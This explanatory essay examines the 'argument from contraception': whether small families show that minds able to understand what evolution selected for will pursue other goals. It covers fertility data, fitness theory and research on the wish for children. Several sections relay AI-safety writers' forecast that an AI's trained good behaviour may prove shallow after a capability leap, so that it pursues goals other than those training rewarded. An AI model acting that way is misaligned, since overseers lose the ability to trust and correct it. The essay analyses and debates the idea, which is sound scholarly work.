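# Fertility choices after contraception: do people who reflect abandon evolution's target?

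## The argument from contraception and the ideas it rests on

Natural selection shaped human beings by favouring genes that reached the next generation, yet people who have contraception often have only one or two children, or none. In the argument from contraception, several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) take this as a warning that a mind able to understand what it was selected for may still pursue something else. Their critics answer that people have kept the desires evolution gave them, including the wish for children, or that evolution never had a goal to abandon.

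### Fitness, proxies and reflection

Natural selection works on inherited differences. If a gene makes its carriers slightly more likely to leave surviving offspring, the next generation has more copies of that gene. Over thousands of generations, a small advantage can make a rare gene almost universal. Biologists use the word "fitness" for success in leaving surviving offspring.

A child carries half of each parent's genes, so a parent with two children has passed on one genome's worth (2 × ½ = 1). A parent with one child has passed on half a genome's worth, and a parent with four has passed on two. These figures are averages. Each child has an even chance of receiving any particular gene copy, so when a parent has two children, on average a quarter of the parent's copies reach neither child.

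In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton extended the measure of fitness to include relatives, because they carry copies of the same genes. A niece or nephew shares on average a quarter of a person's genes through common descent. If a woman's help allows her brother to raise two extra children, she gains 2 × ¼ = ½, as much as from one child of her own. Children he would have had anyway do not count. The resulting measure, inclusive genetic fitness, is how well an individual passes on its genes, through its own offspring and through its effects on the reproduction of relatives.

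Writers on AI call fitness evolution's optimization target, meaning the quantity that a selecting or training process favours, whether or not the resulting mind cares about it. Some of them now doubt that evolution has a target in any useful sense. A proxy is something a mind wants that used to correlate with the target. Sex, status and caring for children are proxies for fitness. A father who would love an adopted daughter as much as a biological one wants to care for a child, not to spread his genes, although that desire usually helped his ancestors spread theirs.

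Reflection, in this debate, means examining one's own desires, including where they came from, and deciding which to keep. A couple who use a condom because they cannot afford a baby this year have made a deliberate choice, but they need not have questioned any desire. Philosophers have studied a demanding form of reflection called evolutionary debunking. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, describe debunking arguments as using the evolutionary origins of values to challenge the grounds for believing that those values are correct. Such a challenge could apply to the proxies as easily as to the target. Someone who came to distrust parental longing because of its origin would be reflecting in this sense, and so would someone who considered that origin and decided to keep the longing.

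### How many children people have

The usual measure of a country's births is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years and had children at today's rate for each age. In rich countries, a rate of about 2.1 keeps the population level in the long run, leaving migration aside. The figure is higher than two partly because about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so a woman needs 2.05 births on average to have one daughter, and partly because some daughters die before they can have children. Aris (2026) explains in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that higher mortality in poor countries raises the figure for the world as a whole to about 2.2.

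Global fertility is now close to replacement. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives a rate of 2.25 children per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. In *Terra Incognita*, the economists Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) think that humanity has probably already fallen below replacement, which no war or pandemic had ever caused. The United Nations' central projection is that this will happen in about two decades. More than two-thirds of people already live in countries with fertility below replacement, according to the Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*.

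National fertility rates vary widely around the average. The US rate fell from 3.65 in 1960 to a record low of 1.57 in 2025 (Chamie, 2026, *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States*). Singapore's rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in the decade to 2025. South Korea's was lower still, at 0.8 (The Korea Times, 2026, *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025*). At a constant rate of 0.8, a hundred women would have about 39 daughters, who would have about 15 daughters of their own.

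The Korean figure was a small recovery, up 0.05 from the year before, and the rate reached 0.9 in the third quarter of 2026. Annual rates can move like this without any change in family size. The rate drops when women postpone having children and rises again when those children are born. Demographers therefore also look at completed fertility, the number of children a group has had by the end of its childbearing years. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, find no rebound in that measure where it has fallen low. They trace the decline both to more women remaining childless for life and to smaller families among mothers. Any account of the decline has to cover both groups, and the reasons for having no children may differ a good deal from the reasons for stopping at two.

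Contraception's share in the decline is less certain than the argument's name suggests. Chamie lists greater control over pregnancy as one factor alongside living costs, financial uncertainty, falling marriage rates and a shortage of suitable partners. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a statistical model to 236 countries and found that the part of the trend common to all of them peaked in 1978. They conclude that none of the commonly cited mechanisms explains the pattern since then. A comment on their paper in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) links the 1978 peak to birth control, with a lag, and adds that real access to birth control is more difficult than superficial accounts suggest. The argument requires only that contraception lets people easily have sex without having a child, a choice their ancestors mostly lacked, even if contraception did not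 cause the decline.

A low national fertility rate does not by itself show that anyone has neglected fitness, because selection compares individuals with one another. A Korean mother of one has more children than her country's current average. Use of the pill is also weak evidence, since a couple may use it for ten years and then raise three children. The relevant comparison is between the number of children a person has and the number he or she could have raised by trying.

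### How the argument developed

Richard Dawkins ended the main argument of *The Selfish Gene* (1976) by claiming that humans, alone on earth, can rebel against their genes. Critics thought this was inconsistent with the rest of the book. In the notes to the 1989 edition, he replied that brains are independent enough of genes to rebel against them, and that people do so in a small way every time they use contraception. He wanted to rebut genetic determinism, and he saw the rebellion as good.

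The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides supplied the mechanism a year later, in *The Past Explains the Present*. Biologists often modelled animals as if they were trying to maximize inclusive fitness. This assumption produced useful predictions about foraging and mating, though few researchers thought it literally described how animals' brains work. Tooby and Cosmides argued that organisms instead carry out adaptations, which are particular mechanisms for finding food, choosing mates or avoiding danger that spread because they worked in past environments. When the environment changes, these mechanisms keep running as before. On this view contraception is hardly a rebellion, because the desire for sex operates as it always has and only its usual result has changed.

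Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, brought this idea to the subject in a series of blog posts in 2007. *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* uses taste as its main example. A liking for sugar and fat led early humans to scarce calories and now leads their descendants to food that harms them. In *Thou Art Godshatter* he asked why evolution had not given people a single desire to spread their genes. He answered that selection has no foresight, and that for most of history no brain could have understood such a goal, let alone worked out how to serve it. People instead got many separate desires, which they now pursue whether or not reproduction follows. Sex with birth control was one of his examples.

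In 2022 Nate Soares, of the same institute, used the point to make a forecast about AI. In a post on what he called the "sharp left turn", quoted at length in the online dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, he wrote that apes ate and mated because of hunger and pleasure, and could not have reasoned from their genetic interests. Humans can reason in that way, but when they gained the ability they did not start to eat and mate for the sake of their genes, and they went on to invent condoms. Soares expects that a leap in AI's abilities will similarly show that the good behaviour it learned in training was shallow. Researchers use the term inner misalignment for cases where a trained system pursues goals other than the one its training rewarded.

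The role of reflection is clearest in an earlier paper by Soares, *The Value Learning Problem*, which circulated in 2015. He considers the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what its designers had meant and then do it. He replies that understanding an intention does not compel anyone to act on it. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sexual pleasure to promote reproduction do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent.

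Many religious opponents of contraception reason that sex has a natural purpose, reproduction, and that it is wrong to frustrate that purpose. But they ascribe the purpose to God, whom they take to be wise and good. Hardly anyone draws the same conclusion from natural selection alone. The example shows that people do not accept a purpose merely because a causal process favoured it, but it leaves open whether they can accept one that they find in how they were made.

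### The premises

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection shaped human minds by favouring genes that raised inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Many people with contraception could raise more children than they do.
3. Many of them know, at least roughly, why sexual desire and parental love evolved.
4. This knowledge does not lead them to try to pass on more of their genes.
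5. Therefore a mind can understand the target behind its own making without adopting it.
6. Therefore a mind able to reflect will tend to drop the target that selection or training favoured.

The fifth statement claims only that something can happen, so a single well-informed person who feels no pull towards passing on as many of her genes as possible is enough to establish it. Soares's sentence about contraceptives supports only this claim. The sixth statement is about what usually happens and why. It also requires that people once held the target and that reflection moved them away from it, and birth rates alone can't establish either.

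The second premise has also been disputed. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* Jacob Cannell points out that individual failure to reproduce is normal in nature, since only a tiny fraction of animals breed in many species. He prefers to judge the human species as a whole, and he estimates that humans outnumber a typical great ape species by more than four orders of magnitude. His opponent in the dialogue replies that each person's reproduction should be compared with what they could have achieved by trying. Few men take much interest in donating sperm, although it is an easy way to have many biological children, and very many couples who could raise a child take care not to conceive one. The reply seems right as far as individual motives go. A seal that loses every fight for a mate has tried to reproduce and failed, while a man who has never thought of visiting a sperm bank has not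 tried to have children that way. Cannell can point to exceptions, including men who donate for little or no pay and some who have committed felonies to father more children. These few people behave much as a fitness maximizer would, but their rarity is evidence for the fourth premise.

### Four readings of small families

Small families are compatible with at least four accounts of what people want. More than one may be true of the same person, but they lead to different predictions.

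On the rejection reading, people examine what evolution favoured and reject it. The wish for children should then weaken as people think about where it comes from, and those who have thought about it most should want fewer children than otherwise similar people who have not. Childfree people, who have no children and want none, should be able to give considered reasons that came before the decision, and cheaper housing or childcare should make little difference to them. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick report that the recent fall in fertility is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, which fits this reading poorly. Less educated people can also reflect on whether to have children, but a decline driven by knowledge of evolutionary theory would be unlikely to follow this pattern.

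The proxy reading holds that people never had evolution's target as their own goal and have kept the desires that once served it. Learning about evolution should then change very little, and people should go on wanting love, sex, standing and, perhaps, children, without caring how many copies of their genes result. Whether they should want children depends on which desires evolution gave them. In the simplest version, it gave them a desire for sex, and children followed until contraception cut the link. Most people with reliable contraception should then have no children, or have them for reasons unconnected with any inherited desire. The essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* disputes this version. If evolution also gave people a desire for children as such, most of them should choose to have some and then stop, because one or two children can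 satisfy a wish for a child but not a wish for as many descendants as possible.

According to the circumstance reading, people want more children than they have, but money, work, housing or the lack of a partner stands in the way. Sarah Harris, a mother in Vermont whom Brian Mann interviewed for NPR's *U.S. birth rate drops to record low* (2026), said that the cost of raising a child had convinced her that one was enough, and that in another era she might have had more. If her case is typical, surveys should find that people want more children than they end up having, and births should rise when the obstacles shrink. This is hard to check from birth statistics, as the Korean recovery shows. In The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026), the ministry attributes the rise to more marriages, more people in their thirties and more positive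 attitudes towards having children. More marriages may mean that an obstacle has gone, while more positive attitudes are a change in what people want. The larger age group adds births but does not directly raise the total fertility rate, which already adjusts for age.

Even a large gap between the number of children people want and the number they have would not show that they hold evolution's target. A woman who wants three children and has one may still want far fewer than she could raise. The circumstance reading mainly removes evidence that people reject the target, because when someone forgoes a child she wanted but could not afford, this does not show what she would give up on reflection.

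According to the last account, the fitness reading, having a small family does not reduce the parents' genetic contribution to later generations. Parents who have fewer children can give each one more resources, and those children may then have more surviving offspring. A grandchild carries on average a quarter of a grandparent's genes. If a couple has two children who each have three of their own, each grandparent therefore has 6 × ¼ = 1.5 genomes' worth in the third generation. If a couple has four children who each have one, the figure is only 4 × ¼ = 1. The account predicts that people from smaller families will have enough extra children or grandchildren to make up for having fewer siblings. Childless people could compensate by helping relatives, but to replace two children of their own, they would have to bring about four nieces and nephews who would not otherwise have existed.

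## Deciding whether evolution had a target

Counting grandchildren shows whether having a small family lowers evolutionary success only if descendants are the right measure of success. People who debate the argument from contraception mostly agree about birth rates. They disagree about what natural selection favours and have proposed at least four answers: a gene's share of the gene pool (all the gene copies in a breeding population), the inclusive fitness of an individual, the size of the population, and persistence of any kind. A couple with one child does badly by some of these measures, while humanity does very well by others.

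### Four candidates

Imagine 1,000 animals that reproduce by cloning. Half of them carry a gene that makes them take food from the others and spoil some of it. The 500 carriers leave 500 offspring, and the 500 non-carriers leave 400. The gene's share rises from 50% to 55.6% (500 ÷ 900), while the population falls from 1,000 to 900. If both groups keep reproducing at the same rates, the next generation has 500 carriers and 320 non-carriers. The gene's share is then 61%, and the population has shrunk to 820.

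A formula that George Price published in 1970 shows why the shrinking population does not hold the gene back. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, gives it in this form:

change in the average of z = cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is any trait, and w is relative fitness, an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average. The covariance, cov(w, z), measures how much the two rise and fall together. The last term is the average difference in z between parents and their offspring, weighted by relative fitness, and it is zero for clones. Suppose z is 1 for carriers of the greedy gene and 0 for the rest. A carrier's relative fitness is 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11, a non-carrier's is 0.8 ÷ 0.9 = 0.89, and the covariance is 0.056, which is the increase in the gene's share of the population. If a drought halved everyone's number of offspring, both relative fitnesses and the covariance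 would stay the same, because the formula doesn't depend on the population's size.

Greedy animals leave more offspring than their neighbours, so in this example greed raises both individual fitness and the gene's share. The two conflict when a gene increases its share while reducing its carrier's fitness. In a sexual species, a gene copy normally reaches half of its carrier's offspring. Suppose one variant gets into 90% of them but cuts their number from four to three. It leaves 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 copies on average, against 4 × 0.5 = 2 for an ordinary gene, so it spreads even though its carriers have smaller families. Wilson mentions a real case in his review of Samir Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, make the plant male-sterile. Mitochondria usually pass to the next generation through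 seeds rather than pollen, so the plant loses one of its two ways of reproducing without any loss to these genes.

Neither measure counts DNA molecules. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) points out that an animal could keep several extra copies of its genome in every cell using few extra resources. If selection favoured having more of the molecules themselves, such extra copies should be common, yet organisms generally make no more than they need. Selection favours inherited differences that produce more individuals with the same differences.

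Persistence is the broadest candidate for evolution's target, but it concerns survival in general rather than natural selection. By this standard, anything that lasts or gets copied succeeds, whether it is a gene, an idea or a rock at the foot of a mountain. Humans would succeed extraordinarily well if they settled other galaxies, however few children each couple had. Price's formula for natural selection instead compares carriers of one variant with carriers of another, and a gene that spreads at its population's expense can reach 100% of a population that is on its way to extinction.

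The candidates give different verdicts on the same facts:

| Candidate target | What counts as success | A couple who could raise four children and choose one | Humanity so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gene's share of the pool | A variant becomes more common than its rivals | Usually a loss | No verdict, since one variant's gain is another's loss |
| An individual's inclusive fitness | The individual has offspring and helps relatives to have more | A loss, unless relatives or later descendants make up for it | No single verdict, since it differs from person to person |
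| Population size | There are more people | A tiny loss | A great success |
| Persistence | Humanity, or something it makes, lasts | Almost no effect | A success |

### Whether selection favours fitness or only traits

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala doubts that any single quantity is the target. He argues that selection favours particular traits, that the favoured traits keep changing, and that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours them. His main example is England's peppered moths, most of which were once pale because birds found pale ones harder to see. When factories blackened some cities, dark moths became better camouflaged there and more common. After the pollution fell, most were pale again.

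Sotala then imagines breeding the moths himself, with simplified genetics in which one gene has a pale and a dark variant. Of 100 moths, 36 have two pale copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies, which makes 120 pale copies and 80 dark ones. He likes pale moths, so he breeds all 36 of the first group, three-quarters of the second (36) and half of the third (8). If each of these moths contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the next generation receives 5,400 pale copies and 2,600 dark ones. The fitness of the pale variant is 5,400 ÷ 120 = 45, and that of the dark variant is 2,600 ÷ 80 = 32.5.

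The breeder wanted pale moths, so it would be odd to say he was breeding for fitness. The two fitness figures show how strongly he favoured pale moths. If he had preferred dark moths, the dark variant would have had the higher figure, because whatever a breeder selects has the highest fitness by definition. The calculation is the same when birds do the selecting. Sotala concludes that in the wild, too, it is more accurate to say that selection favoured a colour than that it favoured fitness.

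Sometimes selection reverses without any outside change. Sotala describes a textbook's example of bacteria that make both a toxin and its antidote. While these bacteria are rare, they prosper by killing their competitors. Once all the survivors are immune, making the toxin wastes energy, and strains that stop making it grow faster. When no strain makes the toxin, making the antidote wastes energy too. After the bacteria have lost the antidote, a new toxin-producing strain can kill them, and the cycle begins again.

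A commenter on the essay accepted most of this biology but denied that selection picks its favoured traits at random. A breeder could pick a colour at random and then decide which moths live, but in the wild the favoured colour depends on the existing state of the environment. Dark moths spread in the cities because they survived and reproduced better there.

The commenter seems right about what explains the changes. Knowing only that selection has favoured pale, dark and then pale moths does not tell us which colour it would favour on red sandstone, but knowing that birds eat the moths they can see gives us a good idea. The same explanation covers the bacteria, since making the toxin and giving it up each spread when they lead to more surviving descendants. Still, one explanation can cover many traits without any animal having it as a wish. Dark wings and parental love both spread because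 they helped genes reach the next generation, but moths and people inherited the traits themselves.

### Counting eight billion people

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, accepts that evolution had a target and argues that humans have hit it. He says evolution has a utility function (a ranking of outcomes from worse to better), which he takes to be something like the number of copies of human genes. He considers today's population of more than eight billion a success by any reasonable measure, and he dismisses disputes about the exact measure as nitpicking.

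Cannell also argues from archaeology. If intelligence tended to turn a species against reproduction, there might be traces of earlier intelligent species that died out, such as ruined cities built by dinosaurs or relatives of the elephant. Nobody has found any, which he takes as evidence that intelligence does not commonly have this effect. A commenter replied with two other possible explanations and favoured a combination of them. Intelligence might often turn a species against reproduction but be so rare that few ruins exist, or intelligent species might usually leave biology behind, with humans the first to come close. If intelligence is that rare, the missing ruins are weak evidence about what it usually does to a species.

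The strongest objection came from the commenter TekhneMakre, who later debated Cannell at length. TekhneMakre described two genes. Gene A gives its carriers slightly more offspring than their neighbours, but each copy slightly lowers everyone's number of offspring. Gene B gives its carriers slightly fewer offspring than their neighbours, but each copy slightly raises everyone's number. Gene A takes over and gene B disappears, although a species full of gene B would be larger. If selection favoured a higher number of gene copies, gene B should have won.

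Another commenter found this measure absurd, because a gene that cut a population from a million to ten would score perfectly as long as all ten survivors carried it. That outcome would be a disaster for the species, but the example does not show that selection would prevent it. Cannell replies more convincingly that species and local groups also compete, and that those ruined by such genes die out, which favours defences against them. TekhneMakre accepts that this kind of selection exists but thinks that nearly all the selection that shaped humans took place within the species, where relative share decides the outcome. Cannell's argument requires competition between groups to have been strong enough that selection mainly favoured a large population, and he offers no evidence that it was.

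TekhneMakre also objects to choosing the target after seeing the result. If someone can run a large search, pick out its most striking product and call that the target, every search will count as a success. The large human population is a striking product, but it owes a great deal to technology. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue in which the two continued their argument, TekhneMakre says that technology gives people power, which is useful for almost any purpose. A species that cared only about music would still want food and medicine, and its population might grow as a result.

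Cannell's standard is also very lenient, since he counts only extinction as failure. If the population of eight billion halved ten times, to about eight million, humans would by his own estimate still outnumber a typical great ape species by about ten to one. He rejects forecasts of decline as evidence because he thinks we can judge how evolution has done only by what has already happened. That is a fair rule for forecasts, but TekhneMakre's case rests on what people say they want and what they do when they have a choice, which is evidence from the present.

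By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre had given up the premise, shared by both participants, that humans could be misaligned with evolution, and now doubted that evolution has a utility function at all. In TekhneMakre's sense, an agent with a utility function cares how the long-run future turns out and plans for it. Natural selection does not plan ahead. TekhneMakre compares it to a program that searches for computer-chip layouts with short delays. The program finds excellent layouts but has no preference about what happens to the chips or anything else.

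Cannell replied that any optimizing process has a utility function, which is the direction it pushes in, and that evolution pushes toward fitness. The two sides were using "utility function" in different senses. In Cannell's sense evolution does have one, but that does not mean it wants anything. TekhneMakre proposed a new term, "selection-misalignment", for cases where a process selects strongly for one thing and produces an agent that pursues another. The term covers people who use contraception, and it does not require evolution to want anything.

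Even the direction of selection can be described in several ways. A commenter on Cannell's essay observed that the history of life so far is what one would expect whether selection favoured copies of genes in DNA alone, in either DNA or accurate computer simulations, or in any material that does the same job. The difference would matter only if people one day replaced their DNA or moved their minds into computers, so the past cannot show which was the real target. It makes no difference to a couple deciding whether to have another child, because a child adds copies under all three descriptions.

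### What biologists mean by maximizing fitness

Biologists have argued about a similar question since 1930, when R. A. Fisher published his fundamental theorem of natural selection. Under the theorem, selection increases average fitness at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness, a measure of how much individuals differ in fitness because of their genes. A variance cannot be negative, so the theorem seems to imply that selection can only make a population fitter.

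The greedy animals show what is wrong with this reading. At the start, carriers leave 1 offspring each and non-carriers 0.8, so the average is 0.9. Every animal is 0.1 away from the average, so the variance is 0.1² = 0.01. When generations are separate, as they are here, the theorem's predicted rise is the variance divided by the average, or 0.01 ÷ 0.9 = 0.011. This is correct if nothing else changes, since carriers make up 55.6% of the next generation and the average rises to 0.911. But a larger share of greedy animals also spoils more food. If this leaves every animal with 0.05 fewer offspring, the average falls to 0.861. Fisher's theorem covers only the rise of 0.011. He would have attributed the loss of 0.05 to "deterioration of the environment".

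For decades most biologists took the theorem to describe the whole change. From 1964 onwards, Patrick Moran and others built models in which selection lowers average fitness, so many biologists rejected the theorem. Price showed in 1972 that it is correct if it describes only part of the change. Gardner thinks that this is the part that matters. Greed spreads because it benefits the greedy individual, so a biologist can predict it by assuming that animals act as if to maximize their own fitness, whereas assuming that they act for the good of the species leads to the opposite prediction.

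In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Jonathan Birch (2016) argues that the rise in fitness is only part of selection's effect. Selection makes greedy animals more common, and their numbers lower everyone's fitness, so selection is responsible for the loss as well as the gain. Some defenders of the theorem say that it describes selection in a constant environment. Birch answers that the environment can never be constant in cases like this one, because the spread of a gene changes the environment in which all the genes compete. He seems right. For judging small families, though, it matters more that Birch and Gardner both reject the idea that selection reliably raises a population's average fitness, which counts against Cannell's choice of target.

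Alan Grafen, an Oxford biologist, has tried to give the idea of individuals as maximizers a formal basis. Birch explains that Grafen borrowed the optimization programme from economics: a set of possible strategies and a quantity that the best strategy maximizes. Grafen then proved several links between these programmes and Price's formula. If every individual already uses the best available strategy, there are no differences in fitness for selection to act on, and no available alternative would spread. The reverse also holds. In the version that allows for social behaviour, the quantity maximized is inclusive fitness. The proofs assume that there is no mutation and that all individuals face the same problems.

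Birch objects that a population in which everyone does the best thing may not stay that way. Suppose the best form of an animal requires one copy each of gene variants A and B. If every animal has both, all are equally fit, but after random mating a quarter of the offspring have two copies of A and a quarter have two copies of B, so half the new generation lacks the best form. A population can also stabilize in a state where many individuals do badly. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria and two copies cause severe anaemia, so where malaria is common, selection keeps the gene in the population and some children in each generation are born with the disease. Birch concludes that there may be no universal law by which selection maximizes fitness. Some traits do come close to the best available, and he wants biologists to find out what conditions made that possible.

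Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, reaches a similar conclusion in *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. He distinguishes treating an organism as an agent from treating natural selection as one, a distinction Wilson singles out. A biologist may say that a cactus grows spines to keep animals from eating it. Okasha accepts this as a useful way of speaking if the plant's traits evolved because they contributed to a single overall result, the plant's fitness. He calls this condition unity of purpose, and genes that spread by making a plant male-sterile violate it. Treating selection itself as an agent more often leads to confusion. One reason, which Okasha gives in *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, is that selection moves a population towards higher fitness only under particular conditions and even then usually doesn't take the steepest route, so it does worse than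 a chooser who wanted fitness would.

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, offer a test for which living things could have goals. They ask what would happen to something if it were moved at random within its normal surroundings. Most organisms would survive and could still reproduce. A human gene moved out of its place in the cell could do neither, so it is a poor candidate for having a goal. Saying that a gene has goals can still be a convenient shorthand, like saying that the heart is "for" pumping blood, as long as people remember what the shorthand stands for. Biologists once said that worker bees serve their queen, which obscured how much the workers control her.

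Biologists who treat organisms as maximizers also disagree about which quantity organisms maximize. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, defend inclusive fitness against a rival measure that also credits individuals with the help they receive. Suppose a grandmother's unusually generous help allows her daughter to have a third child. Inclusive fitness credits that child to the grandmother, weighted by relatedness, and removes it from the daughter's total. The rival measure credits it to both. Wild and West object that this counts the same child twice and can give the wrong answer about which behaviour will spread. But if the daughter could raise another child without help and decides not to, she lowers her score on both measures.

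### Versions of the argument that need no goal

If evolution had no goal, nobody can disobey it. Any version of the argument in which people with small families have betrayed evolution therefore fails, and Dawkins's rebellion against the genes is a figure of speech. The argument's first premise is unaffected, because it is only that selection favoured genes that raised inclusive fitness, which can be true even if evolution had no goal.

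Of the four candidates, the gene's share most exactly describes what selection favours within a species, and inclusive fitness approximates it well for whole individuals. The two conflict when some genes in a body gain by making others lose. Family size seldom causes such a conflict, because a couple who have one child instead of three pass on fewer copies of nearly all their genes. Population size and persistence are poor descriptions of what selection favours, however well humanity scores on them.

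The modest conclusion, that a mind can understand what selection favoured without adopting it, therefore still holds. Several critics accept it. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* does not dispute that a selection process can produce a being whose goals differ from what the process selected for. Sotala agrees that a desire, once it exists, keeps operating even if it no longer has the effects that selection favoured it for. Cannell disputes the conclusion, replying that a Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin was pursuing fitness as explicitly as anyone could before biologists had defined it. Perhaps he was, but the modest conclusion allows for some people to pursue fitness.

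The prediction that reflective minds will tend to abandon the target is harder to support. Sotala separates the modest claim from a stronger one, that human behaviour has moved so far from what selection favoured that it is almost unrecognizable. How far it has moved depends on the point of comparison. People today have far more children than they would if nobody cared about having any, but far fewer than if everyone tried to have as many as possible. Both comparisons are accurate, and evolution had no intention that would make either one the proper standard.

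The prediction also requires that people once had fitness as a goal. Selection favoured fitness in moths for millions of years without giving any moth a desire for it. If people never had that desire either, a couple who stop at one child may be following their inherited desires as closely as ancestors who had six.

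## Finding out which desires evolution gave people

Ancestors who had six children may have wanted children, or they may have wanted sex and come to love the babies that followed. Hobcraft points out in *Reflections on Demographic, Evolutionary, and Genetic Approaches* (2003) that either desire would have kept a traditional society reproducing. Past birth rates therefore cannot show which desire people inherited. The difference matters once people can have sex without conceiving. An inherited desire for children would remain, so fertility could become very low only if something else outweighed it.

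### Loving sex, then loving the baby

In *The Moral Animal* (1994), the journalist Robert Wright argued that natural selection did not need to give people a strong conscious desire for children (the economist Bryan Caplan quotes the passage in a 2010 Econlib post). Instead, Wright wrote, selection made people love sex and then love "the consequences that materialize nine months later", whether or not they had looked forward to them. This worked until contraception arrived. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (2016), a review of evolutionary explanations for small families, lists a similar idea called "adaptive lag", which holds that selection never shaped minds to choose the best family size.

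Wright's account includes more than a desire for sex. It predicts that a couple who have an unplanned baby will love it, and that once they know how that feels, they may plan a second. A childless couple might learn the same thing from friends. But a couple who always use contraception may never have the baby that would have made them want children.

In a 2013 post for Econlib, Caplan objects that people could have sex without having children long before modern contraception, ever since cavemen worked out where babies come from. He adds that the US government issued condoms to a whole generation of men during the Second World War, and that these men came home and produced the baby boom.

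A commenter on the post observed that knowing what causes pregnancy is much less useful than having a reliable way to prevent it. If a couple who take no precautions have a 20% chance of conceiving each month, and withdrawal prevents four-fifths of those conceptions, their monthly chance falls to 4%. Their chance of conceiving within two years is still 1 − 0.96²⁴, or 62%, and within ten years it is over 99%. People who understood conception could have had fewer births, but hardly any fertile couple could have had a regular sex life and no children.

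Even with partial control over pregnancy, people who wanted only sex would have taken more precautions and left fewer descendants than people who also wanted children. A wish for children could therefore have spread long before the pill, though Caplan has no evidence about how old knowledge of birth control is or how widely people used it. The baby boom shows that people with access to contraception may want several children. Another commenter attributed the boom to cheap land and well-paid jobs for men, but these explain why couples could afford large families better than why they wanted them.

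Caplan also collects biblical passages in which God promises people descendants as numerous as the stars, or threatens to leave them few in number, so the promise evidently appealed to people long before Darwin. One reader replied that a warlike people may want many fellow tribesmen without each member wanting the work of raising them. The passages could equally reflect a tribal ideal or an inherited wish, so researchers have tried asking people directly what they feel.

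### Longing for a baby

Foster (2000), in *The Limits to Low Fertility*, argued that people inherit a disposition to nurture, something between a desire for sex and a desire for children. Because humans can notice this disposition in themselves, they can turn it into a conscious wish for a child. Together with social pressure, this "need to nurture" should lead most women to want at least one child, and Foster concluded that fertility had probably already reached its lower limit.

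Fertility has since fallen much further in some countries, including Singapore and South Korea. But Foster's premise could be right even though her forecast was wrong. If 60% of women had exactly one child and the rest had none, most women would be mothers, and the fertility rate would be only 0.6 children per woman.

The Finnish population researcher Anna Rotkirch studied the wish for a child. According to Salon (2012), her respondents described "a painful longing in my whole being" and an "unbelievable aching". Some women had felt it since their early teens, others only from their late twenties. These descriptions show that the longing can be strong, but a survey is needed to measure how common it is.

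Caplan's *Baby Fever* (Econlib, 2010) reports a survey of 1,560 Finns on whether they had felt a strong wish for a child of their own. Among people in their twenties, more than two-thirds of women had, and less than half of men. Only 14% of women in their thirties had never felt it, compared with 30% of men. Women were also more than three times as likely as men to feel it often. Caplan infers that women want children more strongly than men do, even though both want almost the same number.

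The longing for a child does not always come before the decision to have one. Rotkirch, Väisänen and colleagues (2011), in *Baby longing and men’s reproductive motivation*, found that about a third of Finnish men first felt it only when they were already trying for a child. Something else must have prompted these men to try, perhaps a partner's wishes. Compared with women, men reported that their longing influenced their decisions less and led to a child less often.

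Brase and Brase (2012), in *Emotional Regulation of Fertility Decision Making*, tested whether "baby fever" is a side effect of the sex drive. They surveyed 337 students and 853 people recruited online. As Live Science reports, they asked how often people felt a bodily desire for "the feel, sight and smell of an infant". Women's ratings averaged 4.22 on a scale from 1 to 9 and men's averaged 2.69, but men reported desiring sex more often. If baby fever were only a side effect of the sex drive, men should have scored higher on both.

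Women's baby fever was usually lower at older ages and after they had children, while men's was higher at older ages, and by their forties men reported it more often than women. The finding about mothers is some evidence against Wright's account, because if the desire came mainly from loving a baby one already had, mothers should feel it more than childless women. Having a child seems to satisfy the desire, although mothers might also feel it less because they are tired.

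People could still have learned the wish from those around them. Brase and Brase found that women's belief in traditional gender roles explained little of their baby fever. This counts against one kind of social influence, but not against the influence of friends' example or parents' expectations. *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives* (2021) treats sex and surviving offspring as the goals of separate evolved motives, but its list of 15 motives starts from evolutionary reasoning, so the separation is an assumption rather than a finding.

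In *Think about it all the time*, Rotkirch (2026) suggests that biology and social influence work together. She thinks young women in particular evolved to respond to reproductive cues, signs that it is a good or bad time to have a child. Examples include holding a friend's baby and having a secure relationship. In the Finnish surveys, about one person in seven first felt baby fever when falling in love or in a steady relationship, and a similar share when a friend or relative had a child. Rotkirch also describes an American experiment in which young adults who saw appealing pictures of parents and children reported a stronger longing for a child than control groups. Most of the effect came from the empathy the pictures aroused, which fits Foster's idea that the wish for a child grows out of a disposition to nurture.

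In 2023, far fewer Finns said they had ever felt baby fever than in 2007. Sixteen years is much too short for genetic change to explain the drop. If the longing has an inherited basis, its strength must depend heavily on people's surroundings, as Rotkirch's account implies. But a wish learned entirely from culture could decline just as quickly.

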